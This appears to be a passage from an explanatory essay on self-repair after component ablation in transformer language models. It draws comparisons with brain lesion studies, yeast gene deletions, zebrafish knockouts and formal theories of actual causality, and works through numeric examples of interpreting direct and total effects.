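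These averages combine mice that responded very differently. In some, each hemisphere kept its information while the other was silenced, but in others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the information in the right, and it did not recover afterwards. Both hemispheres had carried the information beforehand, so Chen and colleagues conclude that redundancy was not enough and that the backup also had to be independent of the part it backed up. When the researchers trained other mice to feel the pole on the left side of the face instead of the right, the dependence reversed, so it seems to come from the task rather than fixed wiring.

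The same condition should apply to a transformer. A later head that gets its information from the ablated head can't replace it, even if both heads carry the same information in the clean run. The backup name movers appear to meet the condition, since they can copy the name from the same stream that the name movers read. Correlated activity in an intact model can therefore help locate possible backups, but it can't show that they would still work after the ablation.

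Compensation can be slower when it involves changing how the brain uses its remaining signals. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes both fast and slow compensation in one experiment. Suppressing small groups of neurons tuned to similar directions in MT, a visual cortical area that responds to motion, biased monkeys' judgements of motion and their confidence in them. But the suppression had little effect when it and the moving image lasted more than 350 milliseconds. The effects also weakened over tens of minutes within each session, which suggests that later areas had changed how they used MT's signals.

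Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, measured the slower forms of compensation in detail. They silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Neurons in LIP track the evidence as an animal decides where to look, but earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether the animal needs them. Two of the monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or right. The researchers silenced LIP with muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to add a receptor to LIP neurons, then silenced those neurons with a drug that activates the receptor.

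At first, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80 to 100% of the time when the other target was correct. The bias then shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500 in most sessions. For the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias was also weaker in later sessions. The fourth monkey showed no such change, but its drug dose varied between sessions, which could have hidden one.

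Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout each session, so the drug had not worn off when the monkeys recovered. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of the experiment, both still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side, so the recovery was specific to the trained decision.

Averaging over a whole session would largely hide such an effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero by trial 500, its average over 1,000 trials is only 5 points. Jeurissen and colleagues think that compensation helps explain why one earlier study found only a small bias and another found none. They also silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as those studies did, and suspect that the earlier injections left many relevant neurons working. They conclude that if silencing a region does not impair behaviour, this does not rule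 out a causal role for the region.

They could not tell which neurons had compensated. Candidates include LIP in the other hemisphere, frontal areas with similar responses, and the unsilenced edges of LIP itself. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reviews an imaging study in which areas of both hemispheres became more active when monkeys chose a target on the affected side after an LIP injection. The review calls the increase "putatively compensatory", and the caution is justified because more activity in an intact area could be the repair or another distant disturbance occurring at the same time.

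Permanent damage can produce the same pattern over a longer period. In *A selective impairment of motion perception following lesions*, Newsome and Pare (1988) destroyed neurons in MT with chemical injections and tested monkeys' sensitivity to motion and, for comparison, to contrast. The lesions selectively impaired motion perception, which later recovered. A researcher who tested the animals only after recovery might have concluded that MT was irrelevant. But Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) give two further reasons to think that intact monkeys rely heavily on it. MT neurons are sensitive enough to account for how well the animals judge motion, and stimulating them electrically changes those judgements. In the study of self-repair, direct effects similarly provide evidence that a component matters when ablating it changes the output little.

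Second lesions can reveal what supported a recovery. According to *Methods matter*, monkeys with permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus have only temporary trouble making eye movements, but damage to both causes lasting trouble. Either structure can drive the movements, as in an OR gate. In *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, a preliminary study, macaques performed worse on memory tasks after damage to part of the left frontal cortex. After about eight weeks, they had improved and the connections between frontal regions had largely returned to normal. After a second lesion on the right, performance recovered only weakly and the connections did not recover. The right hemisphere may therefore have supported the first recovery, though a second lesion may also reduce the brain's general ability to recover.

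### Where the comparison with networks holds

Self-repair in a language model most resembles the fastest of these cases. The mouse's intact hemisphere already held the plan and supplied it within the same trial, as a backup head can supply a name within a single run. In both the mouse and the model, removing the part and its backup together reveals the redundancy.

Unlike an ablated network, a lesioned brain can compensate through experience. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys behaved differently on trial 500 than on trial 1, although LIP was silenced on both. A network with frozen weights retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so it compensates as fully on the first run as it ever will. Connections in the brain also run in both directions, so a silenced region's targets can send signals back to it and to the areas that feed it. In one pass through a transformer, an altered layer can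 affect only the layers after it.

Further training after a removal is a better model of recovery in animals. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons that were important for particular concepts from three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and then retrained the models. The models regained their performance within a few passes through the training data. Concepts that had been in later layers reappeared in earlier ones, in neurons that had already captured similar concepts. Those neurons then represented a blend of old and new concepts.

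Such a recovery is weak evidence about what the removed neurons did in the original model. Retraining changed the model, so its good performance afterward doesn't show that the neurons were unused or that a backup already existed. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* suggests that developers who want to delete a concept permanently may have to keep editing the model during retraining to stop earlier layers from relearning it.

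Retraining a network after an ablation could reduce the problem of off-distribution states by letting later layers adapt to the missing component, as the finch's song circuit adapted to the loss of Nif. But the same training could also teach other parts of the network to do the component's work. Retraining therefore replaces the risk of a sudden inactivation, which is that it disrupts later layers, with the risk of a late test after a permanent lesion, which is that compensation hides the component's original role.

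An experimenter can easily test both conditions on the same network by measuring performance right after the removal, with the weights frozen, and again after each stage of retraining. The first measurement includes any compensation that needs no learning, and later gains come from training. The rats' ten days without practice were meant to separate the two in the same way, but a brain can keep changing without practice.

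### What exact reruns add

Measuring a component's direct effect requires rerunning exactly the same input with every later part frozen at its intact value. No one can do this in an animal. A monkey cannot repeat a trial exactly because it has already experienced the first one, and no current drug or laser can hold the rest of its brain at exactly the activity it would have had without the intervention. The nearest substitute is to silence a second region, but this removes that region's normal contribution along with its response to the first loss.

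Freezing distinguishes the two cases in the table at the start of the section, which behaviour alone could not. Suppose X and Y are components of a network, and the researcher removes X while holding every later component at its value in the intact network. If X supplied half the score, the score falls from 4 to 2, whether or not other components would have made up the loss. If X only kept Y working, the score stays at 4, because Y is frozen and cannot respond to the removal. Unfreezing the later components then shows how much of the score they restore in the first case and how much they lose in the second.

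However, the score would also stay at 4 if X had an instructive role but acted only through Y, as the heads that detect a repeated name do. Mean ablation can help distinguish this from a permissive role because it preserves X's steady input to Y. If Y works normally with the average value, it probably needed only that steady input. If Y fails, the result is less clear, because Y may have lacked information from X or malfunctioned when given an unfamiliar value.

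Freezing the later parts also leaves the altered state as unnatural as before. This doesn't distort the direct effect, because the later parts can't react. But measuring their response requires a run in which they can react, and in that run they receive a stream that may not occur on any real prompt. A researcher can measure that response precisely and repeatably without learning whether the network would ever respond that way to ordinary text.

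## Gene knockouts that show no effect

When geneticists began deleting the genes of baker's yeast one at a time, they ran into the problem that an important gene can appear to do nothing. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* describes an early round of this work covering 2,026 genes, more than a third of the genome. Only 17% were essential for survival in a rich growth medium. Of more than 500 deletion strains grown in parallel, 40% grew measurably worse than normal in a rich or a minimal medium.

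According to *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*, yeast can lose any one of about 80% of its genes without any consequence. But this figure seems to include every non-essential gene. *Power provides protection* reports that about a fifth of yeast genes are essential, and that losing any one of another two fifths has no detectable effect on growth under standard conditions. Losing one of the remaining two fifths slows the yeast's growth without killing it. Even two fifths with no detectable effect is puzzling, because that is well over 2,000 genes.

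There are four common explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up experiment.

| Why the loss doesn't show | How to find out |
|---|---|
| A duplicate gene does the same work | Delete both copies |
| Another pathway achieves the same result | Delete a gene from each pathway |
| The cell changes the activity of other genes in response | Compare gene activity in mutant and normal cells |
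| The cell doesn't need the gene in the conditions tested | Grow the strain in other conditions |

The explanations can overlap, since a cell may respond to a deletion by making more of a duplicate gene's product. But if the test conditions never required the gene, nothing has compensated for it. Likewise, an attention head that appears to do nothing on indirect object sentences may not be needed for them.

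### How much duplicates explain

Many yeast genes began as copies of one another and have since diverged. Gu and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, found that yeast was more likely to compensate for the loss of a duplicate than of a single-copy gene, especially if the two duplicates had similar sequences. Deleting the more active copy was more likely to cause severe harm than deleting the less active one. They estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

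Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007), in *Backup without redundancy*, point out that duplicated genes could be more dispensable for reasons other than one copy compensating for the other's loss. The most important genes may be less likely to duplicate or to keep their duplicates, or the two copies may have divided the original gene's tasks between them, so that the cell needs each one in fewer conditions. To test for compensation directly, Ihmels and colleagues checked whether deleting both copies did much more harm than expected from the single deletions.

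Their data included 90 genes with exactly one duplicate and 300 with none. Deleting a gene had little or no effect on growth for 59 of the duplicates and 47% of the single-copy genes. At the single-copy rate, only about 42 duplicates would have been dispensable, 17 fewer than observed. The same number, 17 of the 59, interacted strongly with their own copy. These two counts also matched closely in each of the two data sets that Ihmels and colleagues had combined, which makes a coincidence less likely.

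The other 42 dispensable duplicates need a different explanation. Ihmels and colleagues consider their figure of 17 in 59, or 29%, close to the lower estimate from Gu and colleagues, but theirs is a share of dispensable duplicates, while the earlier one is a share of all deletions without a visible effect, including those of single-copy genes. If we add the roughly 140 dispensable single-copy genes in the newer data, the 17 make up less than a tenth of the total. That fraction isn't an estimate for the whole genome, because Ihmels and colleagues excluded families of three or more related genes.

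The share may also depend on which genes researchers study. Ihmels and colleagues had data on genes involved in chromosome biology and in the endoplasmic reticulum, where cells fold and process many proteins. *Exposing the fitness contribution of duplicated genes* examines metabolic genes that date from an ancient duplication of the whole yeast genome, and finds that the overlap between copies is enough to explain why each one seems dispensable.

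### Other pathways and other conditions

*Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction* attributes most of the compensation in yeast to unrelated genes. This is called distributed robustness, an idea for which Ihmels and colleagues cite work by Wagner from 2000 and 2005. For example, if a cell can make a necessary substance by two routes, losing a gene on one route may do little harm even though no other gene does the same job. *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that other researchers have challenged the claim that distributed robustness matters more than duplication. The lack of a duplicate does not show that another pathway has taken over, because the cell may not have needed the gene during the test.

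Whether deleting a gene has a detectable effect depends heavily on the growth conditions. Geneticists grew the whole collection of yeast deletion strains in 1,144 assays with various chemicals and environmental stresses, and 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. Almost every gene therefore seems to do something useful, even if deleting it has no detectable effect in a rich medium.

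We can't tell from the 97% why a particular deletion had no effect in the original test. A gene that matters only in the presence of a certain drug may have been idle in the rich medium, or it may have been active there while another gene could compensate for its loss. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless deletion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in each test, it would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over a thousand independent tests.

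### Deleting two genes at once

A pair of genes is synthetically lethal if yeast can survive the loss of either one but not both. This is the extreme form of a negative genetic interaction, in which a double mutant grows worse than expected from the growth of the single mutants. In a positive interaction, the double mutant grows better than expected. This often happens when both genes contribute to the same pathway, because the first deletion has already disabled the pathway and the second has little further effect.

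In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) looked for both kinds of interaction across most of the yeast genome. They used an automated procedure to cross strains carrying different mutations, then measured how well the offspring with both mutations grew. Among about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes, they found about 550,000 negative interactions (roughly 2.4%), where the double mutant grew worse than expected, and about 350,000 positive ones (roughly 1.5%), where it grew better.

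A yeast strain without an essential gene can't survive to be crossed, so Costanzo and colleagues used versions of these genes that work less well as the temperature rises. They grew the yeast at a temperature that weakened the genes without killing the cells. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as other genes. With only complete deletions, the researchers would have missed all of the essential genes' interactions.

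About 1,000 genes still had few interactions. Costanzo and colleagues suggest that some would have more in other conditions or with other mutations present. They also found relatively few interactions for a family of genes for transporting substances across membranes, which they describe as functionally redundant and extensively buffered. This fits the example of three interchangeable attention heads, in which removing any two has no effect. When many genes in a family can do the same job, deleting them two at a time may not reveal the redundancy, even with 23 million double mutants.

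A negative interaction can also appear when neither gene backs up the other. Ihmels and colleagues describe two genes, *ire1* and *hac1*, that activate the cell's response to badly folded proteins. Deleting either one has no effect on growth in a rich medium. But the cell grows very poorly if it also loses a gene that helps proteins fold. Losing the folding gene creates a stress that the cell needs *ire1* and *hac1* to survive, rather than removing a backup for them.

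A joint ablation could mislead in the same way. Removing one component may disturb the residual stream so much that a component with no role in the normal run helps limit the damage. Gong and colleagues guarded against this by also removing random sets of heads whose removal did comparable damage.

### Adding or multiplying the effects

Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, define the size of an interaction as

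ε = W_xy − E(W_xy)

W_xy is the growth rate of the double mutant, relative to a rate of 1 for normal yeast, and E(W_xy) is the expected rate if the two mutations did not affect each other. Suppose deleting gene x or gene y alone leaves growth at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0.4. The expected rate is 1, so ε is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The interaction term for two ablated components uses losses instead of growth rates. In this example, the single losses are 0 and the joint loss is 0.6, so the term is 0.6 − (0 + 0) = 0.6. If the expected rate assumes that the effects of the two deletions add, the two calculations always give results of equal size and opposite sign.

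However, geneticists usually expect effects to multiply. If one mutation leaves yeast growing at 80% of the normal rate and another leaves it at 70%, they expect the double mutant to grow at 70% of 80%, or 56%. Some large screens have instead used the minimum rule, which predicts that the double mutant will grow as fast as the slower single mutant. The table shows the result under each rule if the double mutant actually grows at 50% of the normal rate.

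| Rule | Expected growth | ε | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 | 0 | No interaction |
| Multiplicative | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | −0.06 | Weak negative interaction |
| Minimum | 0.7 | −0.2 | Strong negative interaction |

Mani and colleagues found that 52% of the 13,901 synthetic interactions then listed in a major yeast database came only from studies that had used the minimum rule. They reasoned that most pairs of genes have unrelated functions, so a good rule should give values of ε close to zero for most pairs. When both single mutants grew at 75 to 90% of the normal rate, the minimum rule did worst. Multiplying was also better than taking the minimum for identifying genes with related functions. In one data set, however, the minimum rule gave the least biased results for pairs that included a severely harmful mutation.

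All the rules give the same expected result when at least one of the two mutations has no effect alone, so the choice of rule matters little for the most puzzling cases, in which a gene seems to have no effect until another is missing. It also matters little for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. The logit difference expected after removing both groups is 1.99 if the effects add and 2.02 if they multiply, and the measured value was far below both, at 1.27.

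The scale matters when each ablation does some harm. Suppose a model chooses between two names with a logit difference of 4, and two components each contribute 2. Removing one leaves a difference of 2 and removing both leaves 0, so the effects add and there is no interaction. But the probability of the right name falls from 98% to 88% after one removal and to 50% after both. The joint loss is 48 percentage points, while the single losses total only 20. A researcher who measured probabilities could conclude that the components compensate for each other, although neither changes when the other is removed. Adding effects makes sense for logits because the network adds up its components' contributions, but that reason doesn't apply to probabilities or accuracy.

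### Backup without full redundancy

If one gene could fully replace another, a cell that lost either would be as healthy as before in every condition, and deleting one gene should interact only with deleting the other. Ihmels and colleagues found that duplicate genes that compensate for each other's loss in a rich medium interact with many other genes, about as many as duplicates that do not compensate. Across 51 drugs and environments, deleting one of these compensating genes did at least as much harm, on average, as deleting other genes.

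The two copies in a pair usually interacted with different sets of other genes, which suggests that they have different functions. Even two pairs with nearly interchangeable copies did not meet the test for full redundancy. In each of these pairs, both copies make the same histone, a protein that cells wrap their DNA around. But cells need large amounts of histones, and losing one copy still did harm when certain other genes were missing.

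*The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (2010) revisited the question with about 500 pairs of duplicates. It confirmed that copies often compensate for each other, but presented its other results as contrary to the "backup without redundancy" account. *The extensive and condition-dependent nature of epistasis among whole-genome duplicates in yeast* notes that Ihmels and colleagues drew their conclusion from a small subset of duplicates, and that it conflicts with earlier views on why yeast has kept them. Their result shows that a backup can be partial, but how often this happens is less certain.

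*Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* (Hickman and Rusche, 2007) describes what may be the closest genetic counterpart to a dormant backup head. The yeast proteins Hst1p and Sir2p come from duplicate genes but normally do different jobs. Hst1p works with the protein Sum1p to keep certain genes off. Losing Hst1p switches these genes on much less than losing Sum1p does, partly because Sir2p takes Hst1p's place. Sir2p helps keep these genes off only when Hst1p is absent.

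This example is relevant to Ahmad and colleagues' claim that ablation only releases opposition that was already present. It shows that a biological part can take on a task it doesn't normally do, though we can't infer from it whether attention heads do the same. Someone who had studied Sir2p only in cells without Hst1p might also mistake it for a spare part, when it has its own function.

### When knockdown and knockout disagree

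A knockout disables a gene by changing its DNA. A knockdown leaves the DNA intact and interferes with the gene's messenger RNA, the copy the cell uses to make a protein. In zebrafish, researchers often do this with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to the RNA. If both methods remove the same protein, one would expect them to have the same effect.

*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes work by Rossi and coworkers on *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel development. Zebrafish with a mutation in this gene had no obvious defects, but those treated with morpholinos against it had severely malformed vessels. The mutants also had higher activity in a group of genes called Emilins, which might compensate for the loss, while the fish treated with morpholinos did not. A muscle gene, *actc1b*, gave a similar result. Mutants made more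 of a related actin protein and had only very mild defects, whereas fish treated with morpholinos didn't make more of it and developed severe muscle disease.

The protein is depleted in both cases, so its absence alone can't easily explain why only the mutants respond. Later work traced one such response to the mutant RNA. Many mutations introduce an early stop signal into a gene's RNA, and cells recognise and destroy RNA with this fault. The breakdown can increase the activity of genes with similar sequences, a process called transcriptional adaptation. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* lists three zebrafish genes, *hbegfa*, *hif1ab* and *vegfaa*, for which the response depends heavily on this system for destroying faulty RNA.

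*Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports the same process for the zebrafish gene *appb*. Mutations that introduced an early stop signal increased the activity of two related genes. The increase required the breakdown of the mutant RNA and did not depend on how much Appb protein the fish had. If this account is right, a mutation that prevents the cell from making the RNA should not trigger the response, even though it removes just as much protein.

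Network ablations can have a similar side effect through the final normalisation. Two replacement activations that remove the same information may change the norm of the residual stream by different amounts. They may therefore cause different amounts of compensation, as two ways of removing a protein can.

A rival explanation for the zebrafish results is that morpholinos harm the fish by affecting other genes or by being toxic. In that case, the healthy mutants show how important the gene really is. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* says that such effects often account for the discrepancies. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, note that researchers have also offered this explanation for differences between knockouts and knockdowns in other organisms.

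Injecting a morpholino into mutants that already lack its target can help separate the two explanations. If the morpholino does harm only by disabling the target, it should do little to these mutants. If it does harm in other ways, it should harm them as much as normal fish. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports this test for a gene whose mutants develop normally. After injection with the morpholino, developing arteries were significantly longer in mutants than in normal fish, so the morpholino had stunted the mutants' arteries less. At least part of the harm in normal fish therefore came from disabling *tmem33*. The test does not identify what protects the mutants.

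Other cases give less support to compensation. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* found that fish with a mutation in *chsy1* grew into fertile adults, although earlier knockdowns had caused severe defects. None of the related genes measured had become more active. The mutant RNA had not decreased either, so transcriptional adaptation would not predict a response. Off-target effects of the knockdowns are the simpler explanation, though an unmeasured gene might have compensated.

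A related gene may also be able to compensate for a missing one but not do so. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes fish that lack the muscle gene *smyd1b*. Researchers could cure their muscle defects by making the fish produce more of the gene's duplicate, *smyd1a*, but the fish did not increase *smyd1a* activity on their own. Similarly, an attention head may be able to copy a name but not do so after an ablation.

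### Evolution, time and survival

Evolution makes full redundancy unstable. If a cell loses nothing when one of two duplicate genes fails, natural selection doesn't remove mutations that damage either copy, and eventually one stops working. Ihmels and colleagues take this as a reason to expect duplicates to have separate functions. Training a neural network creates a similar pressure. A backup component that never affects the output gets no training signal to preserve its ability, so it probably needs to be useful on other inputs. The pressure is weaker than in evolution because a weight without a training signal keeps its value unless the training method shrinks unused weights, whereas an unused gene continues to accumulate mutations.

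After a knockout, cells may also adjust the activity of their genes over hours, and a strain can acquire further mutations over generations. In human nerve cells, the compensation among *appb*'s relatives appeared only early in development, and researchers could not detect it in the adult zebrafish brain. *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* argues for studying directly edited fish instead of relying on a mutant line bred from them. A network with frozen weights has no counterpart to these changes, just as it has none to recovery from lesions.

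Geneticists can study a complete knockout only if the organism survives long enough to be measured. Ordinary deletion studies therefore exclude essential genes, and the available strains are those that could survive the loss. A neural network still produces logits with every attention head removed. Researchers can therefore test any combination of components, but no equivalent of cell death shows when the damage is too great for the output to be informative.

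## Deciding what an ablation result shows

A network produces a score no matter how much of it an experimenter removes, so the size of the drop needs interpreting. Comparing the direct and total effects narrows the possible explanations. In the table, an effect is large if it is greater in magnitude than the effects of most components of the same type.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Explanations still open | Next test |
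|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Little makes up for the loss, or the replacement value disrupts later components | Try a second replacement value and compare each loss with the direct effect |
| Large | Small | Later components take over or erase less, or normalisation rescales the remaining logits | Freeze the divisor, compare later components' contributions before and after, and ablate the ones that grew together with the original |
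| Small | Large | The component works through later ones, or they need its steady output | Use the mean instead of zeros, then path patching to find the later components involved |
| Small | Small | The component is idle on these prompts, is a backup, or has effects that cancel out | Check individual prompts and other tasks, then repeat the ablation without the components known to matter |

Small direct and total effects have the most possible explanations. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, adds that a component can influence a second component that influences the answer, yet have no effect on the answer. In Mueller's example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

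Measuring only the final answer can hide how a network builds its intermediate results. Mueller examined a feature that helps Pythia-70M continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit showed no inputs to this feature because the researchers had kept only components that affected the model's answer. By measuring effects on the feature itself, Mueller found its inputs: features that detect numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

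### Causes that have a backup

When a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, it can be unclear whether the component caused the answer, since a backup would have produced the same answer without it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible, or the parts that compensate when that layer is ablated. They suggest approaching the question through Halpern's work on actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events.

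Ablation resembles the "but-for" test used in law, in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two cases where this test fails. In the first, called preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. In the second, called overdetermination, lightning and a dropped match both set fire to a forest, and either would have been enough.

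Under Halpern's definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, holding them at their actual values and changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock does not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause. We cannot make Billy's throw matter in the same way by holding any fact fixed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) calls Billy only the "back-up" cause. In the forest fire example, neither the lightning nor the match meets the second condition alone, so the two together are the cause.

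The same distinction applies to a network that gives the right name whenever its score is positive. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score and everything other than heads A and B subtracts 1. In one version of the network, B adds 2 only when A is missing, and in the other, B always adds 2.

| Run | Score if B steps in | Score if B is always active |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 3 |
| Without A | 1 | 1 |
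| Without B | 1 | 1 |
| Without either | −1 | −1 |
| Without A, with B at its clean value | −1 | 1 |

Both versions still work when either head is ablated, but fail when both are. In the intact network, only A contributes if B becomes active only when A is ablated, whereas both heads contribute if B is always active. The last row applies Halpern's test by holding B at its actual value, as an experimenter does when measuring a direct effect. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the general procedure as testing causality along a path, with variables off the path held at their actual values. But A's direct effect is 2 in both versions, so the experimenter also needs B's clean contribution to distinguish them.

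Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, but this fits GPT-2 small only partly, because its eight backup name movers contribute about a third as much in the clean run as they do without the name movers. Mueller also argues that simple ablation would find the head that is normally responsible and miss only the backup. This holds only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the version where B steps in, removing A leaves the score at 1, so ablation would miss A too.

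Overdetermination may be easier to detect in networks than in forests. Mueller notes that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, because components with similar effects usually add up. For instance, when B is always active, removing A lowers the score from 3 to 1, although the answer stays right. An experimenter who counted only right answers would miss A's effect. Even a continuous score would not show it if a later component had already reached its maximum output with just one of the two signals.

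Under Halpern's definition, what counts as a cause depends on which variables the experimenter includes, so the definition does not settle every case. If the forest model also records whether the fire started from lightning alone, a match alone or both, the lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that an experimenter who adds these variables is interested in how the fire started. Similarly, if two heads in the same layer overdetermine an answer, neither is a cause by itself, but the layer as a whole passes the simple but-for test.

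Erasure is harder to reconcile with the definition. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though it only neutralised a threat it had prompted. The same structure arises when an early component adds 1 to a score and this causes a later component to subtract 1. If the rest of the network contributes 0.5, the score is 0.5 with or without the early component. But if we hold the later component at −1, removing the early one makes the score −0.5, so the early one counts as a cause of the right answer.

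Halpern's remedy is to consider how normal the imagined situation is. Poison without an antidote is presumably abnormal here, since the assassin would not have added the poison if there were no antidote. Similarly, the network may never reach a state in which a later component erases something that is absent. But removing the original head while holding its backup at its clean value may be just as abnormal. Excluding all such states could therefore also remove the reason for calling the original head a cause.

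The direct effect, considered together with how much of a component's output later components erase, better shows which components contribute to the intact network's output, while total effects and joint ablations better show which components the network needs. A component can contribute a lot even if the network hardly needs it, and the reverse is also possible.

### What noising and denoising establish

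Noising tests whether an activation is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. They illustrate an AND gate with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron promotes "Prize" when it receives both words.

If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. Only denoising the neuron restores the completion. Denoising the head's output is not sufficient because the neuron still lacks the input from "Peace", and denoising the embedding of "Peace" is not sufficient because the neuron still lacks the input from "Nobel". The neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output, so denoising can restore a behaviour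 through one late component without revealing the earlier components it relied on.

In an OR gate with two heads, neither head is necessary, but each is sufficient. A later component that passes on their output is both necessary and sufficient. These results don't show how much each head contributed in the clean run, so the experimenter also needs to measure direct effects.

Denoising can also produce false positives when logit difference is the metric. The corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can bring the difference closer to zero and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately.

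Mueller proposes a broader version of the two tests, which ablates active components and injects high activations into inactive ones. Injection can find a dormant backup, which has no activity in the clean run to restore. However, an injected activation may activate a hidden pathway, so the result is evidence of what the component can do rather than what it normally does.

### One head from start to finish

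Suppose a model's average logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 4, of which head H contributes 1. An experimenter replaces H's output with its mean in one experiment and with resampled values in another. The mean adds 0.1 to the difference, while the resampled values add nothing on average. "Divisor" here means the divisor in the final normalisation.

| Run | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|
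| Clean | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Replace H, freeze later components and the divisor | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Replace H, freeze only the divisor | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| Replace H, freeze nothing | 3.67 | 3.57 |

The direct loss is 0.90 with the mean and 1.00 with resampling, but the total loss is only 0.33 and 0.43. At each stage, the two replacements differ by the 0.1 that the mean contributes, so there is no sign that either one causes extra disruption. In both cases, later components restore 0.50, and normalisation then restores another 0.07 by scaling up the remaining difference by 2%. Total self-repair is 0.57, or roughly 60% of the direct loss.

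With the divisor frozen, the experimenter compares each later component's contribution before and after the ablation. Head J's contribution rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and one MLP layer's goes from −0.40 to −0.25. The repair of 0.50 therefore consists of 0.35 from J and 0.15 from the MLP layer erasing less.

The next step is to ablate H and J together, again using means and a frozen divisor. J's mean adds nothing to the difference, so replacing J alone lowers the difference by 0.10. Replacing H alone lowers it by 0.40, and replacing both lowers it by 0.85. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses by 0.35, which matches the increase in J's contribution.

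J might respond to any disturbance of this size, so the experimenter also ablates 20 randomly chosen heads at a similar depth whose removal changes the output about as much as H's does. J's contribution never rises by more than 0.05. But the experimenter picked J because it grew most after H's removal, so a fairer comparison uses whichever later head grows most after each control ablation. The largest of those increases is 0.12, well below 0.35. If H were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest increase. More controls would make the evidence stronger.

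The difference is still 3.15 without H and J, so other components supply most of the model's preference. The experimenter also has not shown that J takes over on ordinary text, or that it does so by a route the network normally uses. At most, the experimenter can conclude that, on these prompts, H directly adds about 1 to the preference for the right answer, but removing H lowers that preference by only 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because J then contributes more.

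### When repair changes which components enter a circuit

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less damaging to circuit analysis than it might seem, because a researcher only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose a circuit includes every head whose removal lowers the performance metric by at least 0.1. If later components make up for 70% of each head's direct effect, removing a head with a direct effect of 2 still lowers the metric by 0.6, and removing one with a direct effect of 1 lowers it by 0.3, so both stay in the circuit.

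Ablation is less reliable for judging borderline heads, especially if the network compensates for some more than others. A head with a direct effect of 0.3 would have a measured effect of only 0.09 after 70% repair and be excluded, while an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.12 would be kept. Rushing and Nanda also make an exception for cases where repair is complete or overcompensates, which they think may happen on narrow sets of prompts. This exception is important because researchers usually look for circuits on such prompts.

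In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' rankings for the indirect object task, name mover 9.9 falls from first place under denoising to twelfth under noising, so a circuit of 26 heads chosen by noising would still include it. The four backups that most resemble name movers fall from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th, so the same circuit would leave out at least one of them. Compensation by the name movers does not explain all of these drops, but a researcher who relied on noising alone would still miss part of the mechanism.

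### Pruning, removing a capability and publishing a circuit

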